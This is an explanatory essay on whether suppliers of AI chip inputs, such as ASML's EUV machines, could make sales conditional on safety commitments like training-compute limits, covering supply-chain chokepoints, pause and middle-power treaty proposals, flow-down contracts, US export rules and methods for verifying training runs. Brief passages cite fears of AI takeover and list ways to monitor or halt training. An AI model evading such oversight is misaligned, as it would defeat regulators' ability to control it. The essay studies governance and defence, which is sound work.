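# Could suppliers of chip inputs make access conditional on AI safety commitments?

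## How is an AI chip made, and who controls what goes into it?

Companies train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on specialised chips, which they buy by the tens of thousands. Making those chips takes machines, materials and components (chip inputs), many of which come from only a few suppliers in a few countries. A firm or state that controls the supply of such an input (a holder) can refuse to sell it. Under conditional supply, holders would use that power to serve only buyers who accept a safety condition, meaning a commitment about how they or their customers develop AI. The commitment would have to reach frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, but these companies rarely buy chipmaking machines or metals themselves.

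Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave what has become the usual argument for working through hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A chip is a physical object that its owner can keep others from using and an official can count, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are information that anyone with a copy can pass on at almost no cost. They added that very few companies can make the best chips. The number of companies varies by production step.

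### From quartz to data centre

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do the huge number of multiplications an AI model requires. American firms design most of them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists Nvidia as the leader, followed by AMD and Broadcom, which designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators. These firms' engineers design the circuits with specialised software, most of which is also American.

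Physical production begins with minerals. Smelters turn quartz into silicon metal, which chemical plants then make extremely pure. Wafer makers melt this silicon, draw out a single large crystal, slice it into thin discs and polish them. The two largest wafer makers, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are Japanese. Chipmakers also need small amounts of other elements, such as gallium and tungsten, and China refines most of the world's supply of several of them.

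The wafers go to a fabrication plant, or fab, which coats them with photoresist, a liquid that hardens or softens where light strikes it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Japan as a leading source of photoresist and other chip chemicals. JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are among the main photoresist producers.

Next comes lithography, the printing of the circuit. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a post by a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, describes the cycle. Light passes through a mask that carries the pattern, or reflects off it, and lands on the wafer. The fab washes away the softened photoresist, etches the surface underneath, strips off what remains and starts again with the next layer. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres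 and serve chip generations from "40 nanometres" down to "7 nanometres". Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and serve the "5-nanometre" generation and everything after it. (The generation names are labels. They no longer match the size of anything on the chip.)

The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine in the world, and in immersion DUV its only competitor is Nikon of Japan. But ASML relies on suppliers for key parts of its EUV machines. A laser from the German firm Trumpf hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each one twice, heating them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius so that they give off EUV light. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the light source, which has more than 450,000 parts. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors that only Zeiss, another German firm, can make.

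Etching tools remove material where the photoresist has left the surface bare, and deposition tools lay down new films. The fab repeats the whole cycle dozens of times. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the main suppliers of etching and deposition tools.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, makes almost all leading AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts its share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90%. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) describes TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines as fully booked. Two rivals, Intel and Samsung, both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*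 (2026). But those were a laptop chip and a phone chip, so they are weak evidence that Nvidia could move its orders. China also has a domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

An accelerator needs fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor so that data can move quickly between them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Their ranking changes quickly. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) shows the Chinese maker CXMT's share of the ordinary memory market rising from 4% to 10% in a year, but lists no Chinese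 firm among the HBM suppliers.

Packaging joins processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC dominates this step too. Assemblers then mount the packages on boards, put the boards into server racks and install the racks in a data centre with networking, power and cooling. By this point the chain has spread across Asia, the United States and countries such as Mexico, and is much harder to trace.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each stage of the supply chain is and found fairly open competition among AI models and cloud services, but near-monopoly in several of the inputs further up the chain. The leading suppliers at each stage are as follows.

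| Step | Leading suppliers and home states | Share of world market |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German-owned) | 74% for three firms (Akimitsu) |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (US) | about 86% (Akimitsu) |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco (Japan), then firms in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea | 90% for five firms (Akimitsu) |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan) | Japanese firms lead |
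| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% (Akimitsu) |
| All fab equipment | ASML; Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 70% for five firms (Akimitsu) |
| Contract fabrication, all chips | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9%, 5.4% in Q2 2026 (TrendForce) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33%, 18% in Q2 2026 (Counterpoint Research) |
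| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% (Akimitsu) |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | 63% for three firms (Akimitsu) |

### What makes an input a chokepoint

A supplier's power over a buyer depends on what the buyer can do if the supplier refuses to sell. A large market share alone does not give the supplier much power. The buyer may be able to find another seller or a substitute product, wait for or fund a new supplier, or change its own design so that it no longer needs the input. An input is a chokepoint if none of these options works for at least some years, because it has few substitutes, the barriers to entry are high, and it is hard to innovate around. Dylan finds that ASML's EUV machines meet all three conditions for now.

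No single firm is a chokepoint for high-bandwidth memory, because a buyer whom SK Hynix turns away can try Samsung or Micron. But SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, and together they had 83% of the market in the second quarter of 2026. If the South Korean government could stop both from selling to a buyer, it would have leverage that neither company has alone.

A standard measure of concentration makes the difference visible. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which Akimitsu uses throughout, squares each seller's share of the market and adds up the squares:

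HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal sellers score 2,500. American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. EUV lithography scores 10,000 and advanced packaging scores 8,100. For high-bandwidth memory, the shares in the table give about 3,900 by firm and about 7,200 by country. The index covers only current sellers, so it doesn't measure how long a newcomer would need to enter the market, which is what a holder most wants to know.

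Akimitsu also explains why threatening to withhold an input can be much stronger than threatening to charge more for it. A price rise increases the cost of the product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by 0.1%, which a chipmaker would hardly notice. If no gallium were available, the chipmaker could not make chips that need it, whatever it was willing to pay. A supplier that demands a promise from buyers instead of more money is therefore using the stronger threat. But an input that costs so little is also cheap to stockpile, which weakens the threat.

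### Who can stop a shipment

A country may be said to "have" a chokepoint because a supplier has its headquarters there or because the work takes place there. The *AI supply chain country report* (2026), by Siyi Liu and Aleksei Turobov of the University of Cambridge, records the two separately. It uses a map that divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to chip design to data-centre capacity. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland supply nine of the elements, but only one is produced in the country. Vietnamese firms supply one element, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither link establishes government control.

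The government of the country where a company has its headquarters can put pressure on management and change the laws that bind the company, but the goods may never cross that country's borders. Governments elsewhere can inspect or close the factories they host, or hold the output at the port, though the owner may decide to build the next factory in another country. ASML's operations extend well beyond its home country. Its *Strategic report* for 2025 lists more than 60 locations on three continents, 5,100 suppliers and €32.7 billion of sales.

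The legal power to stop a delivery matters most for a supply condition, and governments exercise it mainly through export licences. An export licence is official permission to send a particular good to a particular destination. Governments publish lists of the goods that need a licence, usually with technical thresholds, and officials grant, refuse or withdraw licences case by case. In June 2023 the Dutch government began to require licences for ASML's most precise immersion DUV machines. According to Dylan, it issued licences that September for deliveries to China through January 2024, then revoked some of them.

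A state can also claim this power over goods made in other countries. Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), the US Commerce Department can extend American export controls to items that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or software. A Dutch firm may therefore need permission from both the US and Dutch governments to export a machine it assembles in the Netherlands. The chip supply chain uses so much American design software and equipment that few advanced chip inputs are clearly outside the rule's reach.

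### Supplier groups and how they leak

A cartel is a group of suppliers that jointly restrict what they sell, usually to raise the price. Competition law in most rich countries forbids private firms from doing this, but states that own or license a resource can do it openly, as the oil exporters in OPEC do. A commodity agreement is a pact among states to manage the supply or price of a raw material, and some have included consuming countries. A coalition for AI safety would also refuse jointly to sell, but its aim would be to get a safety commitment from the buyer, and it would have the same weaknesses as a cartel.

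One of these is defection, in which a member supplies buyers the group has agreed to refuse, or leaves the group. Another is substitution, in which the buyer replaces the withheld input with another source, material or technique. For example, in 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea responded by building up domestic producers to depend less on Japan (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*).

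A refused buyer can also get the good through third parties, such as a trading company in a country that faces no restrictions. This is called diversion. Sastry and colleagues discuss a registry to counter it, in which every advanced chip would carry a unique identifier and sellers and resellers would report each transfer, so that auditors could trace where a missing chip left the legal chain. Diversion is a much bigger problem for some goods than for others. Small quantities of metal are easy to hide and look the same whoever sold them. An EUV machine is harder to divert because it needs the maker's engineers on site to keep it running, and it can only go to a fab. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 fabs as necessary for AI chip production.

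### Different inputs, or the same one

Coalitions of holders come in two forms, and defection does very different damage in each.

Suppose first that the members hold different inputs which a fab needs all at once: ASML's lithography machines, Zeiss's mirrors and Japanese photoresist. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes such stages as non-interchangeable. More photoresist cannot make up for a missing machine, so output is roughly the number of chips that the scarcest input would suffice for. A single determined holder can therefore stop new production. If ASML withheld its machines, for example, the buyer would still have no new EUV machine even if Japan resumed its sales of photoresist.

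Such holders still have reasons to form a coalition. Members can share the lost sales and the anger of the refused buyer's government, and the buyer has to replace several inputs when it might have managed to replace one. A common condition also keeps each holder from attaching its own. Akimitsu cites a similar result about prices from 1950: when successive monopolists along a chain each add a margin, they sell less at a higher price than one integrated firm would.

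By contrast, when several producers sell the same input, such as nickel, a buyer can draw on the combined supply of all those willing to sell. If producers with 80% of world output refuse, the other 20% is still for sale, and a chipmaker that needs very little can outbid other users for it. A coalition of these producers therefore has to include nearly all of them, and one large defector may be enough to undo it.

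The distinction between substitutes and complements is not always clear in practice. ASML and Nikon sell competing immersion DUV lithography machines, so for that product the Netherlands and Japan are competing suppliers, like two nickel producers. Inputs that look strictly complementary can also partly replace one another. According to Dylan, Dutch officials had complained before 2022 that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese chipmakers compensate for the EUV machines they could not buy.

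## Who has proposed safety conditions, and what would they demand?

Most proposals for a safety condition on chip inputs begin with ASML and its monopoly on EUV machines. The American columnist Matthew Yglesias (2022), in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, came to ASML through a complaint about AI labs. The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had said there was a good chance that AI research would end in an AI takeover or human extinction. Yet their companies did not even air-gap their systems (keep them physically disconnected from the internet), as the law requires for computers that deal with nuclear weapons.

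Yglesias attributed this to competition. A lab that took slow and costly precautions would be more likely to lose the race to a less careful one. Regulation normally solves that problem by binding all competitors, but an American law would not bind Chinese companies, which could then win by using irresponsible methods. ASML had spent $9 billion and 17 years developing EUV lithography, and fabs for modern chips needed its machines wherever they were, so a rule attached to the machines might bind developers in every country, which no single legislature could do.

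The premise is weaker now than in 2022. According to *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes 7-nanometre AI chips without EUV machines, though with low yields. PauseAI wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all intellectual work.

### A ban or a condition

*The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also discusses the German mirror maker Zeiss. Zeiss and ASML are both in the European Union, so the EU could halt exports of EUV machines and their optics. The writer expects the effect to be slow, because fabs would keep running the machines they already had and chip production would stop only as these came to need parts and service from ASML. The writer doesn't know how long that would take.

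The EU could not order this itself, because export controls remain a national power, as the Brussels think tank Bruegel points out in *Revamping Europe's chips strategy*. The Dutch government would have to halt ASML's exports, and the German government would have to halt Zeiss's.

In 2026 a Guardian opinion piece brought the idea to a much larger readership. Its headline and subheading called the AI arms race disastrous, said that only Europe could stop it, and proposed an EU export ban on ASML's machines to force a pause. The news site AInauten, in *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders*, agreed that Europe has this leverage but objected that a ban would hurt European industry first and speed up chip programmes in China and the United States.

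The LessWrong post and the Guardian piece are both about bans. A ban slows AI by making chips scarce, and chipmakers can't regain their supply by behaving better or choosing customers more carefully. The ban therefore has to last as long as the desired pause, and ASML loses its EUV exports throughout. Under a safety condition, ASML could keep every customer that accepted it. The supplier gives up less and buyers have a reason to comply, but someone has to define the commitment and check that buyers keep it.

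PauseAI (2025) put forward a more precise condition on 13 December 2025, when about 25 people protested in Amsterdam. The group called on the Dutch government and ASML to supply only customers who do the following:

- sign binding agreements to observe a moratorium on superintelligence
- let an independent commission check that they keep to it
- hold the companies they sell to to the same terms

The last requirement is a flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges a buyer to impose the same condition on its own customers. A promise not to build superintelligence would not change what TSMC does, since it trains no frontier models. The whole demand therefore depends on TSMC having to get the same promise from Nvidia, and Nvidia from the companies that buy its processors.

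PauseAI does not expect any single country to pause, because a country that races ahead keeps the benefits while the whole world shares the risk. It is therefore interested in a supplier like ASML. A condition on all of ASML's customers would, if it worked, bind competing developers at the same time, so none would have to stop first.

Governments would have to create the commission before it could verify anything. PauseAI lists ten methods the commission might use, including satellite images, records of power use, customs data, inspections of fabs and data centres, and chips that report how their owners use them. Inspections need the host country's consent, so the supplier would have to make that consent part of the condition. PauseAI also says that ASML's machines have remote shutdown switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. If ASML could use them against a customer that broke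 its commitment, the condition would cover machines already installed, which a halt to exports cannot do.

Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed a broader test in the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant in 2026. *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that they would let ASML sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully, sustainably, safely and under democratic control. Their main target is Elon Musk, who plans to make chips through a venture called Terafab. Musk's companies also train frontier models, so he would own both the fab and the AI developer, and ASML could put its condition to the developer almost directly.

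Maheshwari and Barten's test is much vaguer than PauseAI's, though. Officials could argue for years about whether a company develops AI sustainably, and a government could use that wording to refuse nearly anyone. Van Gerven, an editor at the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, shares their worry that AI is moving faster than democratic oversight but thinks only international agreements can set meaningful limits.

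### A treaty among middle powers

One group of researchers has drafted such an agreement for middle powers, meaning advanced or resource-rich states other than the United States and China. The agreement could start without either of those two countries.

The drafters begin with the few options middle powers have. A middle power can't win a race to superintelligence, and it can't on its own persuade a superpower to stop. It may end up allying itself with a superpower and hoping that the superpower, once dominant, respects its sovereignty, which the drafters call the "Vassal's Wager". The wager also depends on the superpower keeping its own AI under control, and the ally has little or no say in that. The drafters conclude that most middle powers would do better to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

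Members would put export controls on all AI-related hardware and software. They would also restrict imports of AI services from non-members. This gives a role to states that make no chip inputs, such as India and Brazil, because American developers also earn money from customers there. The drafters cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents.

A country would have to join a verification system to escape these measures. The drafters point to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the system's rules. In that paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes limits on AI training under a coalition led by the United States and China. Governments would have to accept this safety condition, whereas PauseAI's is for companies to accept. If a country stayed out, its careful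 developers could therefore lose their supply along with the reckless ones.

Under the draft, members would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on the response to each breach. As a developer outside the verification system took up more dangerous work, the response would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. Members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and could claim a right of self-defence. They would escalate together so that outsiders could predict the consequences of crossing a line and no member would face retaliation alone.

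The drafters defend this severity by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear states can deter one another indefinitely because each can destroy the other. They think a developer that automated AI research could widen its lead until nobody could resist it, so deterrence has to come earlier.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, governments could sign without having to punish anyone, and could see how many others were willing to join before bearing any burden themselves. The drafters think the threshold is high enough to put real pressure on a superpower and low enough to reach without one.

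But these percentages measure size rather than control of chip inputs. The main holders of those inputs outside the United States and China are the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, which together have roughly a quarter of world GDP but less than a tenth of the world's people. They could not bring the agreement into force without India or several other populous countries. The agreement could also take effect with neither the Netherlands nor Japan as a member, and the coalition would then have few chip inputs to withhold.

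The drafters expect membership to spread because staying out costs more as the coalition's share of world trade grows. They argue that the rivalry between the United States and China would eventually help. If either joined, the other would face isolation from nearly everyone, so each would have reason to fear being last. This assumes that a superpower cares more about trade than about the chance to build superintelligence first, and the drafters concede that this may stop being true. Leaders who believe that superintelligence is close might accept enormous temporary losses to get there first. MIRI has argued separately that a coalition can do without some countries if it controls advanced chips, fabs and cloud access, but American firms design most of the chips and run most of the cloud.

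A commenter on the proposal raised a problem that would arise much sooner. Members are supposed to absorb retaliation collectively, but Washington can pressure each of them separately and make it attractive to leave early. The drafters' side replied that this was a good point and that they had not had time to address it in the first version. They suggested very heavy penalties for leaving but put more weight on conviction, arguing that a government would be hard to tempt if its leaders believed that, even in the best case, superintelligence would end with an all-powerful United States dismantling their state.

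That seems right for a government that holds the belief, but one that doesn't will compare the penalty for leaving with what Washington offers, and Washington can raise its offer. Many people who write about middle powers worry less about superintelligence itself than about having no access to the best AI.

### Bargaining for access instead

Suppliers could use the same machines and materials to demand guaranteed use of American frontier models. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made an influential case for this kind of bargain. He advised middle powers against building frontier models themselves, because most are too far behind in energy, computing power and talent. He suggested they look instead for bottlenecks, the things that stay scarce as intelligence becomes cheap. His list includes chip inputs, from raw materials to lithography, as well as industrial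 data, robotics and ordinary factories.

Leicht imagines a United States that is barely ahead of China and needs allied industry to turn better AI into economic and military strength. In that situation, it might agree to protect its allies and guarantee them computing power and civilian use of its models. He urges governments to negotiate early because he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important. He also notes that a state might use its leverage to slow AI down. In *The Awareness Gap*, he names export controls on ASML's machines as one way to do this, though he doubts they would serve the economic interests of the Netherlands or the EU.

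The research organisation Forethought published a more detailed plan shortly before events in June 2026 made the question urgent. Its premise is that the United States needs its allies' help to beat China. Countries such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should therefore insist on the same commercial terms as American companies, and on comparable access for their armed forces. They would host data centres for American developers, invest in those companies and support American foreign policy. If Washington still refused, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Its author admits that no government would currently consider this, but sees no credible alternative to depending on American goodwill.

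After using the chips to build superintelligence, the United States might no longer need its allies and could break such a deal by withdrawing their access. Forethought proposes that allies demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the data centres if this happened.

Forethought's plan includes a pause only as a fallback. If the United States is on its way to total dominance, the plan is for middle powers to ask for a slowdown, though the author thinks Washington may well refuse. A pause would be a large sacrifice for a government that sees little risk of losing control of its AI, and it would only postpone superintelligence. The plan therefore adds a demand that the United States design its superintelligence to refuse to crush middle powers. This would be extremely hard to verify, because middle powers would need to know that no retraining, replacement model,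 new law or military attack on the data centres could get round the refusal.

### The June 2026 cut-off

As late as February 2026, Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, were advising middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That strategy works only for a country that can get frontier AI.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie paper by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil (2026), describes how the US government restricted access to two companies' AI models. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the government ordered the company to end all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later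 lifted both restrictions.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes the order as an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government withdrew the controls.

The order did to close partners what Leicht and Forethought had described as a risk. It also showed that an agreement with a developer gives an ally little security. Anthropic had chosen to serve the fifteen countries, but its choice made no difference once the US government objected. An ally that wants lasting access therefore needs something the US government wants, and chip inputs are an obvious candidate.

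Winter-Levy and two co-authors describe four possible futures, which differ in how fast frontier AI advances and how far the best models are ahead of open or cheap alternatives, a gap they call the "frontier premium". Fast progress and a large gap produce "Chokepoint World", where the United States can restrict its best models and has good reason to. In that future, the best strategy for some middle powers may be to hold a position in the AI supply chain that they can use to secure continued access. They find such leverage valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most.

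European commentators were less measured. Euronews published the opinion piece *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026) on 30 June. The Dutch commentator Arend Jan Boekestijn went further in December, months after Washington had lifted the order. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (2026), he proposed that the United States get no more ASML machines unless Europe has access to advanced American models, and that Europe start talking to China if that failed. He also wants Europe to develop its own models, chips and fabs, which would take far longer than withholding machines.

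Europe may not be able to wait long before using the threat. The day before the cut-off, a group of AI experts published *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which access to frontier models becomes "a favour, not a right". The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports that, by the end, Europe has too little computing power to run key systems on its own, and Washington forces it to give up ASML. This is plausible because a continent that depends on American AI for its hospitals and power grids would find it very hard to threaten the United States over lithography.

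Caudron doubts that access is worth such a fight. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, a response to the scenario, Caudron argues that Europe needs the most useful models, not necessarily the most powerful ones. If frontier models turn out to offer little extra value, Caudron has a point, because cheap alternatives would handle most tasks. Leicht, by contrast, now argues in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* that middle powers should join forces and build their own frontier models, which he had earlier called unrealistic.

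A government could in principle ask for both access and safety, and Forethought counts pressure for a slowdown among the possible benefits of stronger middle powers. But Washington would find access much easier to grant. Access gives American developers paying customers and lets the United States keep its lead, which it would have to give up under a moratorium. Washington can also grant access to one country at a time. The Dutch could bargain for access to the models and get it whether or not Japan did, whereas a pause would protect Japan even if only the Dutch had given up sales to bring it about. Access is therefore the natural thing for Washington to offer a government in return for leaving a safety coalition.

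The threat to turn to China also works only when the demand is for access. Forethought and Boekestijn can make it because, as a last resort, they would accept access from any provider. A coalition that wants to prevent dangerous AI everywhere could not make this threat, because it would have to hold Chinese buyers to the same condition as American ones.

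## How would a condition on a machine or a metal bind an AI developer?

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and ASML has no contract with frontier developers. To limit what a developer trains, ASML would need flow-down clauses of the kind PauseAI proposes, which would pass the condition from TSMC to a chip designer such as Nvidia, then to the cloud companies that rent out computing power, and finally to the developer.

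For example, a condition could limit the size of training runs, measured in total arithmetic operations. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning runs above 10²⁴ operations, requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaving smaller runs unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would rule out repeating that run, even though anyone can already download the model. MIRI set the limit low on purpose because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

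### From the toolmaker to the developer

TSMC would promise ASML that it would make AI processors only for designers who accept the limit. ASML's engineers work inside the fab, but they look after machines and have no reason to know whose chips are on a wafer. To check this, an outside auditor would need access to TSMC's order book. If TSMC broke its promise, ASML could delay new machines, then hold back spare parts and servicing.

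TSMC would then need the same promise from chip designers, and a US export-control rule provides a working model. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a fab to presume that any advanced processor is a controlled AI chip. An approved or authorised designer can lift that presumption, as can an approved packaging company that attests to the number of transistors in the finished product.

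The Bureau wrote the rule because fabs had been relying on what designers told them. It found that contracts may forbid a fab from analysing a customer's design file, and that even the file may not show how powerful the chip will be. But a fab knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can get the transistor count from the packager. The fab also collects a vetting form from designers that are authorised but not yet approved, and reports to the Bureau every quarter what it sold them. The Bureau put this duty on fabs because there are many designers but only a few fabs that can make such chips.

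A safety condition could work the same way. TSMC would take orders for AI chips only from designers on a list, and a designer would join the list by accepting the training limit. If Nvidia then supplied a cloud company that had not accepted the limit, Nvidia would lose its place on the list and TSMC would stop taking its orders for AI chips.

Chip designers already set terms on whom their customers serve. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). An accountant can check a revenue share without inspecting any servers. But a revenue share doesn't show what anyone trained, so a training limit would need much more intrusive terms.

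The US government has asked for some of these. Since January 2026, an exporter that wants case-by-case review of a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 or similar chips to China has had to certify that the buyer will screen its remote users (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must also list remote users from China and seven other places, and have an American laboratory test a sample of each shipment. The buyer therefore takes on obligations to the US government about its own customers, but these cover who uses the chips, not how large a model they train.

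The cloud company is the first in the chain that can see how much computing a developer uses. It would write the limit into the rental contract, meter the use and report it to inspectors. It could respond to a breach within minutes by shutting off the servers. But it would be cutting off one of its largest customers, and some cloud companies own shares in the developers they serve, so someone else would also have to check the developer's use.

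Some developers fill most of the roles in the chain themselves. Alphabet, Google's parent, is on the Bureau's list of approved chip designers, runs a cloud business, and trains frontier models. Under a flow-down clause, Google would be making promises to itself, and nobody outside the company would be in a position to notice a breach.

A developer may finish a forbidden training run before ASML, or any other supplier further up the chain, hears of it, and withholding next year's machines does not delete the model. These suppliers can deter a breach by threatening penalties, but only the company or official with access to the data centre can stop one in progress.

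With a metal the chain is longer. A gallium producer may sell to a trader, who sells to a firm that makes chemicals or wafers for the fab. Metal from several producers may be mixed on the way, so tracing one producer's gallium to particular chips would be hopeless. The producer could instead require each buyer to resell only to companies that had signed, but gallium has many uses outside AI, and most buyers in those industries would not understand what they were being asked to promise.

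### How a government can skip the contracts

A government with enough legal reach doesn't need this chain of signatures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a US licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Data centres, foreign fabs and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns them.

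*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale, and to chips built into foreign products. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, with linked data centres counted as one. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation.

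That is roughly 750 H200 chips. At half their rated 16-bit speed, they would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's limit. So the US government already regulates computing power at about the scale a strict training limit would require. It does so by nationality, but it could in principle ask for a safety commitment in the same licence.

The Netherlands and Japan have no comparable rule. Dutch officials can block a machine's export or attach conditions to its licence, but they have little control over chips later made with it in Taiwan, so they would depend on the contracts.

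### What inspectors could verify

The number of operations in a training run is roughly:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Inspectors can count a site's chips and, knowing their peak speed and how long they have been running, calculate an upper bound on what the site could have trained. MIRI would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only two weeks to perform 10²².

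Counting chips is nearly useless at a frontier data centre, because a developer with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. Inspectors therefore have to learn what the chips are doing, particularly whether they are training a new model or answering users of an existing one. MIRI wants tamper-resistant chips that report this themselves. Until those exist, it wants inspectors to have continuous physical access.

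*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the readiness of such methods. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means the method needs significant work, and "low" means it has no working prototype.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness (Barnett and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shipments through makers and distributors | Where new chips went | High |
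| Periodic data-centre inspections | Whether the declared chips are still there | High |
| Gathering chips in declared data centres | Which sites need watching | Medium |
| Monitoring or restrictions at the data centre | What kind of work a site is doing | High |
| Location tracking built into chips | Where chips are, without a visit | Low |
| Usage controls built into chips | What each chip may run | Low |
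| Outside evaluation of models | What a particular model can do | High |

These grades cover only technology. A supplier would also have to demand the host government's consent to inspections, as nuclear exporters do with safeguards. The high grade for monitoring at the data centre looks generous. Kill switches and limits on the connections between chips are simple to understand, but the same row includes attempts to classify the work from external measurements, and a developer hiding a training run would try to make it look like something else.

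A fixed limit also becomes less effective over time, because better training methods let developers get more capable models from the same number of operations. MIRI would therefore restrict research on AI algorithms as well, which is much harder to police because a chip registry wouldn't reveal new ideas.

Outside safety testing is a less demanding condition, so more developers might accept it. The developer would agree to let independent evaluators test each frontier model before release, and the cloud company would withdraw service if the developer refused. This needs no new technology, and a signed test report is easy to pass up the supply chain to TSMC and ASML.

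But testing covers only the models that a developer hands over. To know that no other model exists, evaluators need some of the same information about large training runs that a limit would require. Someone also has to decide what happens after a bad result, because if the developer can release the model anyway, the condition produces information without restraining anyone.

### Phones, laptops and memory

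A lithography machine prints whatever pattern is on the mask. TSMC's advanced lines make processors for phones and laptops as well as AI chips, so ASML can't withhold a machine from AI chip production alone. The Bureau's list of 33 approved designers shows the range of industries that depend on such lines. It includes Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, which design phone chips, along with Boeing and the medical and industrial supplier Honeywell.

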